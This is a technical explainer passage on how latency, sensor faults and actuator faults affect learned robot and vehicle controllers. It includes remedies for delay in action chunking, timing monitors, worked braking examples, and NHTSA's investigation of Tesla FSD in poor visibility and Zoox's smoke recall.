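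SmolVLA has less than a quarter of π0's parameters, yet its measured latency on the RTX 3090 is 13 times the estimate for π0 on the RTX 4090. The RTX 3090 is an older card, but software probably accounts for much of the gap. The estimates assume that the processor always runs at full speed. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) explains that real programs lose time to gaps between operations, inefficient code and memory traffic that such estimates leave out. Jiang and colleagues checked their estimates against a version of π0 that other engineers had carefully tuned for the RTX 4090. It needed 37 ms with three cameras, against an estimate of 30 ms. *RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 273 ms on the same type of card for the related model π0.5 in PyTorch, the usual programming framework. An engineer who designs a control loop around 31 ms could therefore be wrong by a factor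 of nine.

### Four ways to hide the delay

If the robot switches to each new chunk when it arrives, the arm may jerk because the new chunk doesn't fit its current movement. The chunk's actions are also based on an old observation, and the robot cannot respond to anything new until the next chunk arrives. Researchers have proposed four main remedies.

The first is inpainting at inference time, which Black, Galliker and Levine introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). The name comes from image editing, where a program fills in a missing area to match the rest of the picture. The method works as follows:

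1. The robot takes an image and continues with the old chunk. The software estimates how many steps, d, the inference will take.
2. It fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to the old actions that the robot will carry out in the meantime.
3. In each refining pass, it adjusts the rest of the chunk so that it follows on from the fixed actions. Later actions from the old chunk have less and less influence, and the end of the new chunk is free.
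4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot starts at the first action after the fixed ones.

The method works with an existing model, but the adjustments take time. On the RTX 3090, they raised Agouzoul's latency from 405 to 470 ms, and therefore d from 20 to 23. The software also needs a value for d in advance. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a robot model that uses inpainting, estimates it from the average of the last ten inference times. When an inference takes unusually long, the robot carries out more old actions than the software had fixed, and the join with the new actions may be rough.

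The second remedy simulates the delay during training. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) gives the model the correct first d actions of each training example and trains it to produce only the rest. The simulated delay, d, varies from example to example, so the model learns to continue a movement after different delays. This remedy requires retraining the model but adds no computation when the robot runs. Agouzoul measured a latency of 403 ms with it, practically the same as without it.

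Instead of matching the old actions, the third remedy gives the model the position that the robot will have reached when the new chunk begins. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, calculate this position from the current one and the actions still to come:

predicted state = current state + sum of the next d actions

If a gripper is at 10 cm and will move 1 cm in each of the next three steps, the model receives the predicted position of 13 cm. Tang and colleagues found that existing models make too little use of this input and rely mostly on the images. They therefore train the model on the same image paired with robot states and actions from different later moments. Since the image alone no longer determines the right action, the model has to use the state. Adding the planned moves to the current position gives an exact prediction only if actions are changes of position, and an approximate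 one if they set speeds or forces.

The fourth remedy adds a small correction network that runs in every control step. Sendai and colleagues give it the latest observation, the large model's planned action, some of the large model's internal features, and the action's position in the chunk. The robot adds the network's output to the planned action. During training, the large model stays unchanged, and the correction network learns the difference between the action in a human demonstration and the large model's planned action. On the RTX 3090, the correction network took 7 ms, which fits within a 20 ms control period.

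### How the remedies compare

The original tests of the four methods used different models and software, so Agouzoul rebuilt all four in common code and compared them under the same conditions. The study grew out of a bachelor's thesis and has not yet been repeated on physical robots.

The first tests used Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics simulations in which a policy controls forces and objects move quickly. Agouzoul ran 2,048 trials in each of ten environments. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, the policy solved fewer than 40% of trials on its own and more than 90% with the correction network. Training with simulated delay did better than inpainting at all but the smallest delays. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, inpainting was barely better than no remedy.

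Kinetix gives the policy 679 numbers that describe the scene, so the correction network receives fresh, exact information at every step. Working from camera images is harder. The second set of tests used LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm with two cameras has to complete 40 tasks, such as placing objects. Agouzoul used SmolVLA with chunks of 50 actions.

| Method | Success without delay | Success at d = 20 |
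|---|---|---|
| No remedy | About 61% | 10–12% |
| Inpainting | About 75% | About 20% |
| Simulated delay in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| Predicted robot state, trained for delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | About 56% |
| Correction network | About 70% | About 58% |

SmolVLA would have a delay of 20 steps on the RTX 3090 at 50 Hz, so the fall from 61% to 10–12% at that delay is not an extreme case. Objects in LIBERO mostly stay still until the robot moves them, so most of the loss probably comes from the robot's own movement during the delay. That would explain why predicting the robot's position helps so much.

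However, the result for the predicted state is too favourable, because Agouzoul used the true future positions from the recorded demonstrations, which a real robot would not have. He calls it an upper bound. The robot's actions in LIBERO are speeds and its state consists of positions, so he could not simply add up the actions, and he followed the code of Tang and colleagues instead. A similar shortcut made little difference on Kinetix, but he does not consider that conclusive for LIBERO.

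Each LIBERO figure comes from 400 trials and is uncertain by about ±5 percentage points, so the two best methods are effectively tied at d = 20. At delays of 4 to 15 steps, the correction network led by about ten points. The test used the same d for every method, so it did not account for the extra time inpainting needs. It also executed all 50 actions of each chunk, which would leave a real robot with no actions to execute during the next inference.

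The biggest simplification is that d never varied within a test. On real hardware, d would change with the load on the processor and the network. Agouzoul expects this to favour the correction network and simulated delay in training, but did not test it.

### What newer methods change

Later papers refine the same ideas. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also moves the correction into training, to avoid the latency that inpainting adds. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) blends the old and new actions gradually instead of holding some actions completely fixed. Its tests cover delays of only up to four steps, or 80 ms at 50 Hz, well below the latencies measured for SmolVLA and π0.5.

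*RAVEL* reduces the latency itself. Chen and colleagues keep a queue of future actions at different stages of refinement. In each control step, one pass refines the whole queue and the first action is then ready, so the robot no longer has to wait for ten passes over a new chunk. On an RTX 4090, this cut the time between an observation and the first action from 273 to 93 ms. The slow part of the model, which interprets the images and the instruction, runs separately in the background, while a small image encoder gives the action expert current images.

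Chen and colleagues also tested several methods on moving objects in a simulation that kept running while the models computed. *RAVEL* with the image encoder succeeded in 47% of 1,800 trials. The best competing method reached 35.5%, and several earlier methods did no better than the model without them. Chen and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, so the results are less independent than Agouzoul's. The results still suggest that success on LIBERO is a poor guide to performance on moving objects, since even the best method failed in more than half of the trials.

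In *JEPA-Tuner*, Qu, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how the model's internal representation of the scene will change as the robot carries out its next actions. This covers more than the robot's position. If the robot is pushing a cup, for example, the prediction can include the cup's movement. They argue that methods which make the new chunk of actions continue the old one can make the robot follow its previous path too closely and respond less to changes.

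### What a prediction cannot contain

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the future environment unknown. The prediction in *JEPA-Tuner* covers more, but it still starts from an old observation and the robot's planned actions, neither of which can contain information about an event that no sensor has yet observed.

Suppose a person reaches into the path of a robot arm just after the camera has taken an image. If inference takes 405 ms, the model first finishes the chunk based on that image, then takes another 405 ms to produce the first chunk based on an image that shows the hand. At 0.5 m/s, the arm travels about 40 cm in these 0.81 s. Inpainting or a predicted robot state would make the movement smoother but would not shorten this delay.

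Asynchronous execution can hide the delay by giving the robot answers more often, but it doesn't make each answer arrive sooner. Jiang and colleagues estimate that with the slow cloud link, it raises the rate from 3.7 to 50 answers a second. Each answer is still based on an observation that is 273 ms old.

Of the four remedies, only the correction network would receive an image of the hand within one or two control steps. But it learned its corrections from demonstrations, and if nobody reached in front of the arm in those recordings, there is little reason to expect it to stop the arm. Such cases need a separate, faster safeguard, such as a sensor that stops the arm directly.

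### Timing monitors

A late result is easier to detect than a wrong one because a monitor needs only a clock. The camera stamps each image with the time it was taken, and each program passes this timestamp on with its results. When a command is ready, the monitor calculates the age of the data by subtracting the oldest timestamp among the data used to produce the command from the current time.

The timestamp has to record when the measurement was taken. If a program adds it when the image arrives, it leaves out any delay before then. The camera's and computer's clocks also have to agree. If the camera's clock is 100 ms ahead, every measurement looks 100 ms newer than it is. Timestamps also show irregular intervals between images, which corrupt velocity estimates.

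The monitor then compares the age of the data with a limit. In the braking example, it must raise the alarm when the data are 0.38 s old so that the backup system still has time to brake. For a loop that corrects continuously, the limits are the delay margin and the jitter margin.

If a program crashes, it produces no commands, so the monitor has no command age to check. A watchdog timer covers this case. It counts down, and the program must reset it every cycle. If the timer reaches zero, it triggers an alarm or a prepared response.

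Que and colleagues built a watchdog into their system for mapping occupied space. When a new map is late, the watchdog sends the previous one, shifted to allow for the car's movement and marked as stale. The deadline was 100 ms, and over 300,000 frames the system always delivered a map within 110.2 ms. It overran by up to 10.2 ms because the timer ran as a program on the main processor and sometimes started late. A separate timer circuit would avoid this. The test used a substitute workload because the full mapping network needs about 1.3 s per frame on that chip.

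The old map cannot show a pedestrian who first appears in the missed frame. With maps half a second old, the network's recall for pedestrians fell from 14.8% to 11.6%. The researchers note that even 14.8% is far too low for a braking system. Averaged over all frames, the loss from late maps is about 0.003 percentage points, because late frames are rare. But this average assumes that late frames are no more common when a pedestrian appears.

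Timing monitors would probably not have prevented the crash in Tempe, since nothing suggests that the measurements were old. They also cannot detect when a camera resends an image with a new timestamp.

### How many missed deadlines a loop can tolerate

A single missed deadline rarely makes a control loop unstable. The number of consecutive misses the loop can tolerate depends on how far the plant moves while the old command is still being applied.

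The carriage shows this with a short calculation. Suppose the controller issues a command every 0.1 s, k is 5 per second, and there is no other delay. At an error y, the carriage moves towards the target at 5y per second, which removes half of the original error in each period. If the next m deadlines are missed, the same command stays in force for m + 1 periods, and the error becomes:

new y = (1 − 0.5(m + 1)) · old y

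| Misses after each new command | 10 cm error becomes | If this repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 cm | The error dies out |
| 1 | 0 cm | The error disappears |
| 2 | −5 cm | The error dies out |
| 3 | −10 cm | The carriage swings back and forth for ever |
| 4 | −15 cm | The swings grow |

As long as the model never misses more than two deadlines in a row, the error at least halves between one new command and the next, whatever the pattern of misses. The loop therefore stays stable even if the model misses two out of every three deadlines. A single miss removes the error completely only because of the particular numbers used here.

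Real-time engineers call a limit on missed deadlines a weakly-hard constraint. It can cap the misses in a row or in a window, for example at two in any ten consecutive periods. For a known, repeating pattern of misses, *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) describes each period by a matrix, where the system keeps using the old command after a miss. Multiplying the matrices shows whether errors shrink or grow over the whole pattern.

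Engineers usually know only the limit on missed deadlines, not which ones will be missed. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Maggio and colleagues, 2021) therefore considers every sequence of hits and misses that the limit allows. It calculates the joint spectral radius, which is the largest average factor by which errors can grow per period under any of these sequences. If it is below 1, errors die out under all of them.

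Like the delay margin, this guarantee requires a linear model of the loop, so it does not cover a policy that turns images directly into commands. Stability also only means that errors eventually die out, which is not enough for a car that must stop within a fixed distance.

For large models, the hardest part is justifying the limit on missed deadlines. Que and colleagues measured miss rates that varied tenfold between runs with the same workload, and that were about ten times higher when the processor had been busy beforehand than after a fresh start. A processor may also miss many deadlines in a row, for example when it overheats and stays slow until it cools down.

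## What do faulty or missing sensor readings do to a learned model?

A measurement can be wrong even if it arrives on time. Mud can cover part of a lens, a thermometer can age, or a loose plug can cut off a laser scanner for half a second. In the equation yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ), a sensor fault changes h or v, or removes y, but leaves the plant itself unchanged.

Bulusu distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure occurs when the error breaks a safety limit. Suppose the distance sensor in the braking example reads 15% too high. The estimate reaches 45 m when the obstacle is 39 m away, an error of 6 m. The car still stops with 1.8 m to spare, so there is no failure.

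### Eight kinds of sensor fault

In the table, d is the true distance to the obstacle, q is the true brightness of a point in a camera image, and y is the reading.

| Fault | Formula | Possible cause | Effect on the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = d + b | A knock shifts the sensor's mounting | The car hits the obstacle if b exceeds 7.7 m |
| Slow drift | y = d + r·t | The sensor ages a little every day | At r = 0.1 m a day, the margin lasts 77 days |
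| Wrong gain | y = g·d | A workshop fits a new lens and keeps the old calibration | The car hits the obstacle if g exceeds about 1.2 |
| Stuck value | yₖ = yₛ for all k after s | A program keeps sending the same image | If the reading sticks above 45 m, the car never brakes |
| Added noise | y = d + n, with n random | Electrical interference or vibration | The car tends to brake early |
| Dropout | No y | A loose plug or a lost data packet | Depends on what the software puts in the gap |
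| Saturation | y = min(q, q_max) | Low sun shines into the camera | The obstacle disappears in a white area |
| Obstruction | y = T·q + (1 − T)·A | Fog, smoke, dust or mud | The obstacle fades into its background |

Noise makes the car brake early because a single reading below 45 m triggers the braking rule, even if the true distance is greater. Noise harms speed estimates more. If two distance readings taken 0.1 s apart each have a typical error of 0.5 m, the closing speed calculated from them has a typical error of 7 m/s.

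In the formula for obstruction, T is the share of light that gets through and A is the brightness of the fog or smoke itself. In fog, T shrinks exponentially with distance, so if 5% of an object's contrast survives at 100 m, about 26% survives at 45 m. The camera is working properly, so a test of its electronics would find no fault.

Bulusu describes an attack called RockDrone, in which a single tone makes parts of a drone's gyroscope resonate, so the gyroscope reports a biased rate of rotation. The estimator passes this bias to the controller that keeps the drone level, and the drone becomes unstable. Attackers can also shape false measurements to look like ordinary noise, which defeats an estimator designed to filter out noise.

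### A distance that is 25% too large

If the distance estimate is always 25% too large, it reaches 45 m when the obstacle is 36 m away. The car travels 4 m during the normal latency, which leaves 32 m for braking. At the obstacle, v² = 20² − 2 × 6 × 32 = 16, so the car hits it at 4 m/s.

A controller that keeps adjusting the brakes does worse than the simple rule in this example. Suppose that, once braking begins, it continually calculates the deceleration needed to stop within the estimated distance. With 32 m left, the estimate is 40 m, so it brakes at only 5 m/s². It brakes harder as the car gets closer, but doesn't reach the limit of 6 m/s² until 13 m before the obstacle. Even ignoring further latency, the car hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. Feedback can correct for a hill or a gust of wind because the sensor measures their effects, but it can't correct for an error in the sensor itself.

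### How feedback can hide a faulty sensor

A biased sensor can look healthy when a controller uses it to hold a set value. Suppose a controller has to keep a reactor at 80 degrees, and its thermometer reads 5 degrees too low. The controller adds heat until the thermometer shows 80, so the reactor settles at 85 degrees while the log shows a steady 80. A model trained on this log would treat the wrong temperature as normal. Slow drift is even harder to notice. Bulusu warns that it may stay hidden until the controller reaches the limit of its actuators or begins to oscillate.

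A sensor with the wrong gain can make a stable loop unstable. The carriage on a rail, with k = 5 per second and a delay τ of 0.2 s, has a kτ of 1.0. This is below the limit of 1.57, so its swings shrink. If the position sensor reads 60% too high, the controller corrects every error 60% too strongly. This raises kτ to 1.6, and the swings grow.

### Why the network's answer still looks plausible

A conventional program may stop with an error message when its input makes no sense. A neural network performs the same additions and multiplications on any input of the right size, so it always produces an output. A network that sorts images into classes computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

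pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The network's probabilities always add up to 1, so unless the engineers have added a class for unusable images, the network has to divide that total among the ordinary classes, even if the image is pure static.

A fault can also raise the network's confidence without adding evidence. Suppose the score is 1 for "clear road" and 0 for "obstacle", which gives a probability of 73% for clear road. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If such a network has no constant terms, a fault that multiplies every input by five also multiplies the scores by five, to 5 and 0, and the probability rises to 99.3%. With constant terms, the scores still grow roughly in proportion to the inputs when the inputs are very large. Rescaling the inputs first prevents this effect, but other kinds of corruption can still widen the gap between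 the scores.

A model that estimates distance usually returns one number. If training minimises the squared error and an image contains no useful information, the best estimate is the average distance for similar images in the training data. So if the dark images in the training set showed obstacles at an average of 60 m, a covered camera may produce an estimate near 60 m. That is too far to trigger the brakes, and a simple range check that rejects −5 m or 900 m would accept it. For images unlike any in the training set, training doesn't determine the estimate.

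Object detectors have a further weakness, because they assign a confidence only to the objects they find. If glare hides a stopped car, the detector returns the same empty list as for an empty road, with no confidence value for the missed car.

### Why several sensors can amount to one

Adding a second sensor seems the obvious protection, but a model trained on healthy sensors may barely use it. Suppose a car has a lidar with a typical error of 0.5 m and a camera system with a typical error of 2 m, and the two errors are independent. To minimise the average squared error, a model should weight each sensor by one over its squared error:

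lidar : camera = 1/0.5² : 1/2² = 4 : 0.25

The lidar gets 94% of the weight and the camera 6%. The combined error is 0.49 m, barely better than with the lidar alone. If the lidar reads 25% too high, the car begins to brake at 36.4 m and hits the obstacle at 3.3 m/s, compared with 4 m/s without the camera.

A neural network can change how much weight it gives each sensor from one image to the next, but training still pushes it to rely mainly on the lidar. Once it has learned to read the lidar, adding the camera can reduce its error by only 3%, so training does little to teach it to judge distance from images. The ordinary test score would not reveal this weakness. Engineers can check for it by removing one sensor at a time from the test recordings, then repeating the test in simulation with the control loop running.

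Another approach is to run a separate detector on each sensor and brake if either one finds an obstacle. This causes more false alarms but misses fewer obstacles. If each detector misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only 0.01% of the time. But the misses aren't independent if one cause affects both sensors. If smoke blinds both sensors to 0.5% of obstacles, the car misses at least that 0.5%, which is fifty times as many.

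Bulusu notes that a fusion system may also misinterpret its data when calibration drifts, even though each sensor works correctly. For example, if a camera has turned by one degree relative to the lidar, the two disagree by about 0.8 m at a distance of 45 m. The system might then match the lidar points from a pedestrian with the part of the image beside the pedestrian.

### Data missing by chance and data missing because of an event

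A loose plug that fails at random removes easy and difficult moments alike. Dust that blinds a camera removes mainly the moments when the car needs it most. Statisticians separate these cases by asking whether the probability of a gap depends on the missing value. In the simplest case it doesn't:

P(missing | x) = P(missing)

The overall share of missing data isn't enough to tell whether readings are missing at random or for a reason related to what they would have shown. Suppose a car records 100,000 images, 1,000 of which show a stopped vehicle ahead, and 1% of all images are missing. If they are missing at random, about 10 of the 1,000 images of stopped vehicles are lost. If dust clouds cause the gaps, and the vehicles have stopped because of the dust, 500 of the 1,000 might be lost, even though the overall share of missing images is still 1%.

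The same problem can distort the test, because engineers often delete incomplete recordings before they train or evaluate a model. In the second case above, this would also remove the 500 hardest images from the test set, so the score would measure performance only on the easier half.

### What to put in the gap

A neural network usually needs a number for every input, so the software must fill in any missing reading. In the braking example, suppose the last good reading is 46 m, just above the threshold, and the next second of data is missing.

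| Value in the gap | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Last reading, 46 m | Does not brake until the data return, and hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s |
| Average from training, 60 m | The same |
| Zero | Brakes at once and stops in time, but would also brake hard on an empty road |
| Prediction: 46 m minus 20 m for each second | Brakes after 0.1 s and stops with 6.7 m to spare |

The prediction works best here because the obstacle is stationary and the car's speed is known. If the closing speed were wrong by 2 m/s, the predicted distance would be wrong by 2 m after one second and 20 m after ten.

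Replacing missing readings with an average value causes extra problems when gaps are short and frequent. If the average is 60 m and every second reading is missing, the sequence 46, 44, 42, 40 m becomes 46, 60, 42, 60 m. With readings 0.1 s apart, a program that calculates speed from successive readings would show the obstacle moving away at 140 m/s and then approaching at 180 m/s.

The best way to fill a gap in the readings also depends on the control loop. If the software repeats the carriage's last position, the controller repeats its last command, just as after a missed deadline, so too many gaps in a row make the swings grow. If the software fills the gaps with zero, which here means "on target", a carriage that starts 10 cm from the target moves to 5 cm and stays there. Filling with zero is much safer for stability, but the controller no longer responds to a gust of wind during the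 gaps.

When software fills in a missing sensor reading, the network receives the value in the same form as a real measurement. Engineers can therefore add an input that is 1 for a real reading and 0 for a filled-in one. The training data must include missing readings for the network to learn how to use this input.

### What training with dropped sensors gains and costs

Engineers can create such examples by deliberately removing a sensor's data from part of the training set. The lidar and the camera from the earlier example show the effect. Assume that distances vary around their average by typically 20 m, that the model combines the two sensors with fixed weights, and that the software replaces missing lidar readings with the average distance. If the lidar is missing from a share p of the examples, training minimises:

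(1 − p) · (squared error with both sensors) + p · (squared error without lidar)

Solving this for different values of p gives the typical errors below. The last column shows the error in the estimate when the obstacle is 45 m away and the lidar reads 25% too high, ignoring ordinary noise.

| Training | Weight on lidar | Both sensors work | Lidar missing | Lidar reads 25% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
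| Complete data | 94% | 0.5 m | 18.8 m | 10.6 m |
| Lidar missing from 1% of examples | 48% | 1.1 m | 9.8 m | 5.5 m |
| Lidar missing from 20% of examples | 5% | 1.9 m | 2.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Lidar missing from 20%, and the model receives a missing-data signal | 94% when present | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 10.6 m |

Without the signal, removing 20% of the lidar data means that losing the lidar hardly affects the model, but its error in normal operation is almost four times as large. The model also now depends on the camera instead, and a camera that reads 25% too high would cause an error of 10.7 m.

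The missing-data signal removes this drawback because the model can use different weights in each case. But it helps only when the software detects that the data are missing. A stuck or miscalibrated lidar still counts as present, and the model gives its readings as much weight as before. Training with dropped sensors therefore doesn't replace checks for wrong readings, such as residual tests.

A real network has far more freedom than this model, so the numbers would differ. It also has limited capacity and might lose some accuracy even with the signal. More importantly, engineers usually remove training data at random, often from clear-weather scenes, and the network then learns how well a camera works alone on a clear day. In smoke, the camera may fail together with the lidar, so a test that removes one sensor from clear scenes will overstate the benefit.

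### Glucose and gas sensors

An insulin pump that doses automatically relies on a glucose sensor under the skin. A common rule for correcting a high value is:

dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity

Suppose a patient's target glucose is 110 mg/dL, their true glucose is 200 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL (the sensitivity). The right dose is 1.8 units. If the sensor reads 25% too high, it shows 250 mg/dL and the dose becomes 2.8 units. This lowers the patient's glucose to 60 mg/dL, below the usual hypoglycaemia threshold of 70 mg/dL. Automated pumps use more elaborate calculations, but a high reading still increases the dose.

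A car can release its brakes as soon as a better measurement arrives, but an insulin pump can only stop delivering more insulin. The insulin already delivered keeps working for hours, so an error of a few minutes may have a much longer effect.

The pressure of a sleeping patient lying on the sensor can also make it read too low. Suppose the reading falls from 140 to 130 mg/dL in five minutes while the true value stays the same. A model that extended this trend for half an hour would predict 70 mg/dL, and the pump might stop the insulin unnecessarily.

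Glucose sensors can also lose data because of a dangerous event. When glucose falls below about 40 mg/dL, they typically show only "low" instead of a number. If a program treats "low" as a missing value and fills in the patient's average, it erases a reading that calls for an urgent response.

Gas sensors in chemical plants tend to drift slowly as contamination builds up on their surface. Suppose gas A produces a signal of 1.0 and gas B a signal of 1.3, and a model has learned to separate them at 1.15. If the signal from gas A rises by 0.02 a month, the model misclassifies gas A as gas B after eight months. Its confidence in the wrong answer then grows as the signal moves further past the boundary.

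### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The US road safety regulator has been examining what happens when a camera-based driving system's view is degraded and the system fails to detect it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added software, which the regulator calls the degradation detection system, to warn drivers when camera visibility was too poor.

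NHTSA opened the case *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on 17 October 2024 over four crashes. In each, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury.

By 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

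NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the same day, in a second summary with the same title. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and includes six more incidents that may be related. The concern applies to the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to the regulator. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and it would apparently have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, the regulator still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

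On 2 July 2026, the regulator sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Request 7 breaks the warning down into a series of times. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, Tesla must state how long it takes:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage;
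- from the first detection until the alert to the driver;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

Tesla must also describe any braking or steering at or before disengagement, and list the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s when it enters fog in which its cameras can detect a stopped vehicle only within 50 m. It needs 33.3 m to stop, so it has 0.83 s to detect the vehicle, alert the driver and begin to brake. A driver who isn't expecting an alert may well take that long to react. The system therefore has to respond to the fog before it can detect a vehicle, which is difficult if it judges visibility with the cameras that the fog has impaired.

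The regulator also wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the detector, and how often the detector was right or wrong. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. A higher alarm threshold would disturb drivers less often, but the detector would miss more cases of poor visibility.

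In a 2024 update, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The regulator asks Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the changes affect drivers. It also requests all material underlying an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defending the decision to give up radar by saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). That can happen if a system combines its sensors badly. Giving equal weight to the lidar and camera in the earlier example would produce an error of 1.03 m, twice that of the lidar alone. With suitable weights, however, an independent second sensor does not increase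 the average error. An average over mostly clear days would also miss the second sensor's main benefit, which is in fog.

Tesla's general position is that the driver remains responsible. In a separate investigation of FSD, the company argued that it had repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. The July letter requests technical evidence of this and asks whether several public claims are accurate, including a post by Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene.

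The evidence shows that the warning system failed in several ordinary conditions, but not how often it fails. When an alert comes in time and the driver takes over, there is rarely a crash report, and the March summaries give no mileage in poor visibility to compare the crashes against. The true number of crashes could also be higher than nine, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them. The regulator has not formally found a defect.

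Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those about individual crashes and driver alerts, but left the deadline for request 7 unchanged. Bloomberg News reported in March that the analysis could provide the basis for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in mid-October, described the investigation as under way. By December 2026 the regulator had announced neither a recall nor a closure. Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather, which would help in fog only if the system recognised the fog in time.

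### Zoox and the smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote operator guided it out, and the emergency crew then closed two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt, according to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

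Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox had already released an update to the fleet on 15 July, less than four weeks after the event. The company owns and controls every vehicle, so it could update them all at once. It says it found no other event of this kind, but it has published no test results for the new software.

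Zoox's vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but this one still entered the smoke. The report attributes this to the software's response, not a broken sensor. The smoke came from the emergency that the vehicle needed to avoid, so its view was worst where a mistake could do the most harm. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that, a week earlier, the top US road safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

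## What happens when actuators do not carry out the model's commands?

Even a correct and timely command can cause an accident if the actuator delivers a different force or motion. Ordinary wear is enough to cause this. Bulusu mentions valves that stick, motors that lose torque, and gears that develop play. A short formula covers several of these faults:

u_delivered = Λ·u + b

Here u is the list of commands, one for each actuator. The diagonal matrix Λ multiplies each command by its own factor λ, and b adds a fixed amount. A healthy actuator has λ = 1 and b = 0.

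In the table, the braking car is again travelling at 20 m/s, with 41 m left when its brakes act.

| Fault | What one actuator delivers | Possible cause | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of effectiveness | λ·u, with λ between 0 and 1 | Worn brake pads | At λ = 0.7, the car hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s |
| Offset | u + b | A bent steering linkage | The car pulls to one side |
| Stuck actuator | b, whatever the command | A jammed valve | If the brakes stick at 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 12.4 m/s |
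| Floating actuator | Nothing | A cut power cable | The car hits the obstacle at full speed |
| Saturation | u, but never more than a limit | A wet road | At a limit of 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s |
| Rate limit | u, but only after a gradual rise | A weak hydraulic pump | If braking takes 1 s to build up, the car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s |
| Backlash | No change until the command has crossed a gap | Worn gears | Small steering corrections have no effect |

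The last three don't fit a fixed λ and b, because the loss depends on how large the command is or how it changes. Healthy actuators have such limits too, but the limits become dangerous when they are tighter than the designers assumed.

Locked and unpowered actuators call for different responses. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a locked robot joint, which can no longer move, from an unpowered one, which swings freely under gravity. A robot may still be able to stand on a locked knee, but not on an unpowered one, which folds.

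### Brakes that deliver 70%

If the brakes deliver only 70% of the commanded 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s decelerates at 4.2 m/s². At an obstacle 41 m ahead, v² = 20² − 2 × 4.2 × 41 = 55.6, so the car hits it at 7.5 m/s, even though the distance estimate was right and the command came on time. Stopping within 41 m takes at least 20²/(2 × 41) = 4.9 m/s², so the brakes can lose almost 19% of their force without causing a collision.

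The simple braking rule never checks the result of its command. A controller that measures the deceleration could detect the shortfall and command 6/0.7 = 8.6 m/s² instead. If the brakes accept that command and the correction takes effect within 1.5 s of the start of braking, the car still stops in time. If 6 m/s² was already the strongest command the brakes accept, the controller cannot correct the shortfall.

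### What feedback can correct

The carriage on a rail shows why a small loss often does little harm. With λ = 0.7, the carriage moves at 3.5 times the error per second instead of 5 times, so the error shrinks by 50% every 0.2 s instead of 63%. The carriage still reaches the target but takes longer.

A carriage stays where it is when its motor is weak, whereas a drone or a walking robot falls over. Suppose the tilt y of such a machine grows by itself at a rate of 3 per second, while the controller reduces it at a rate of 5λ:

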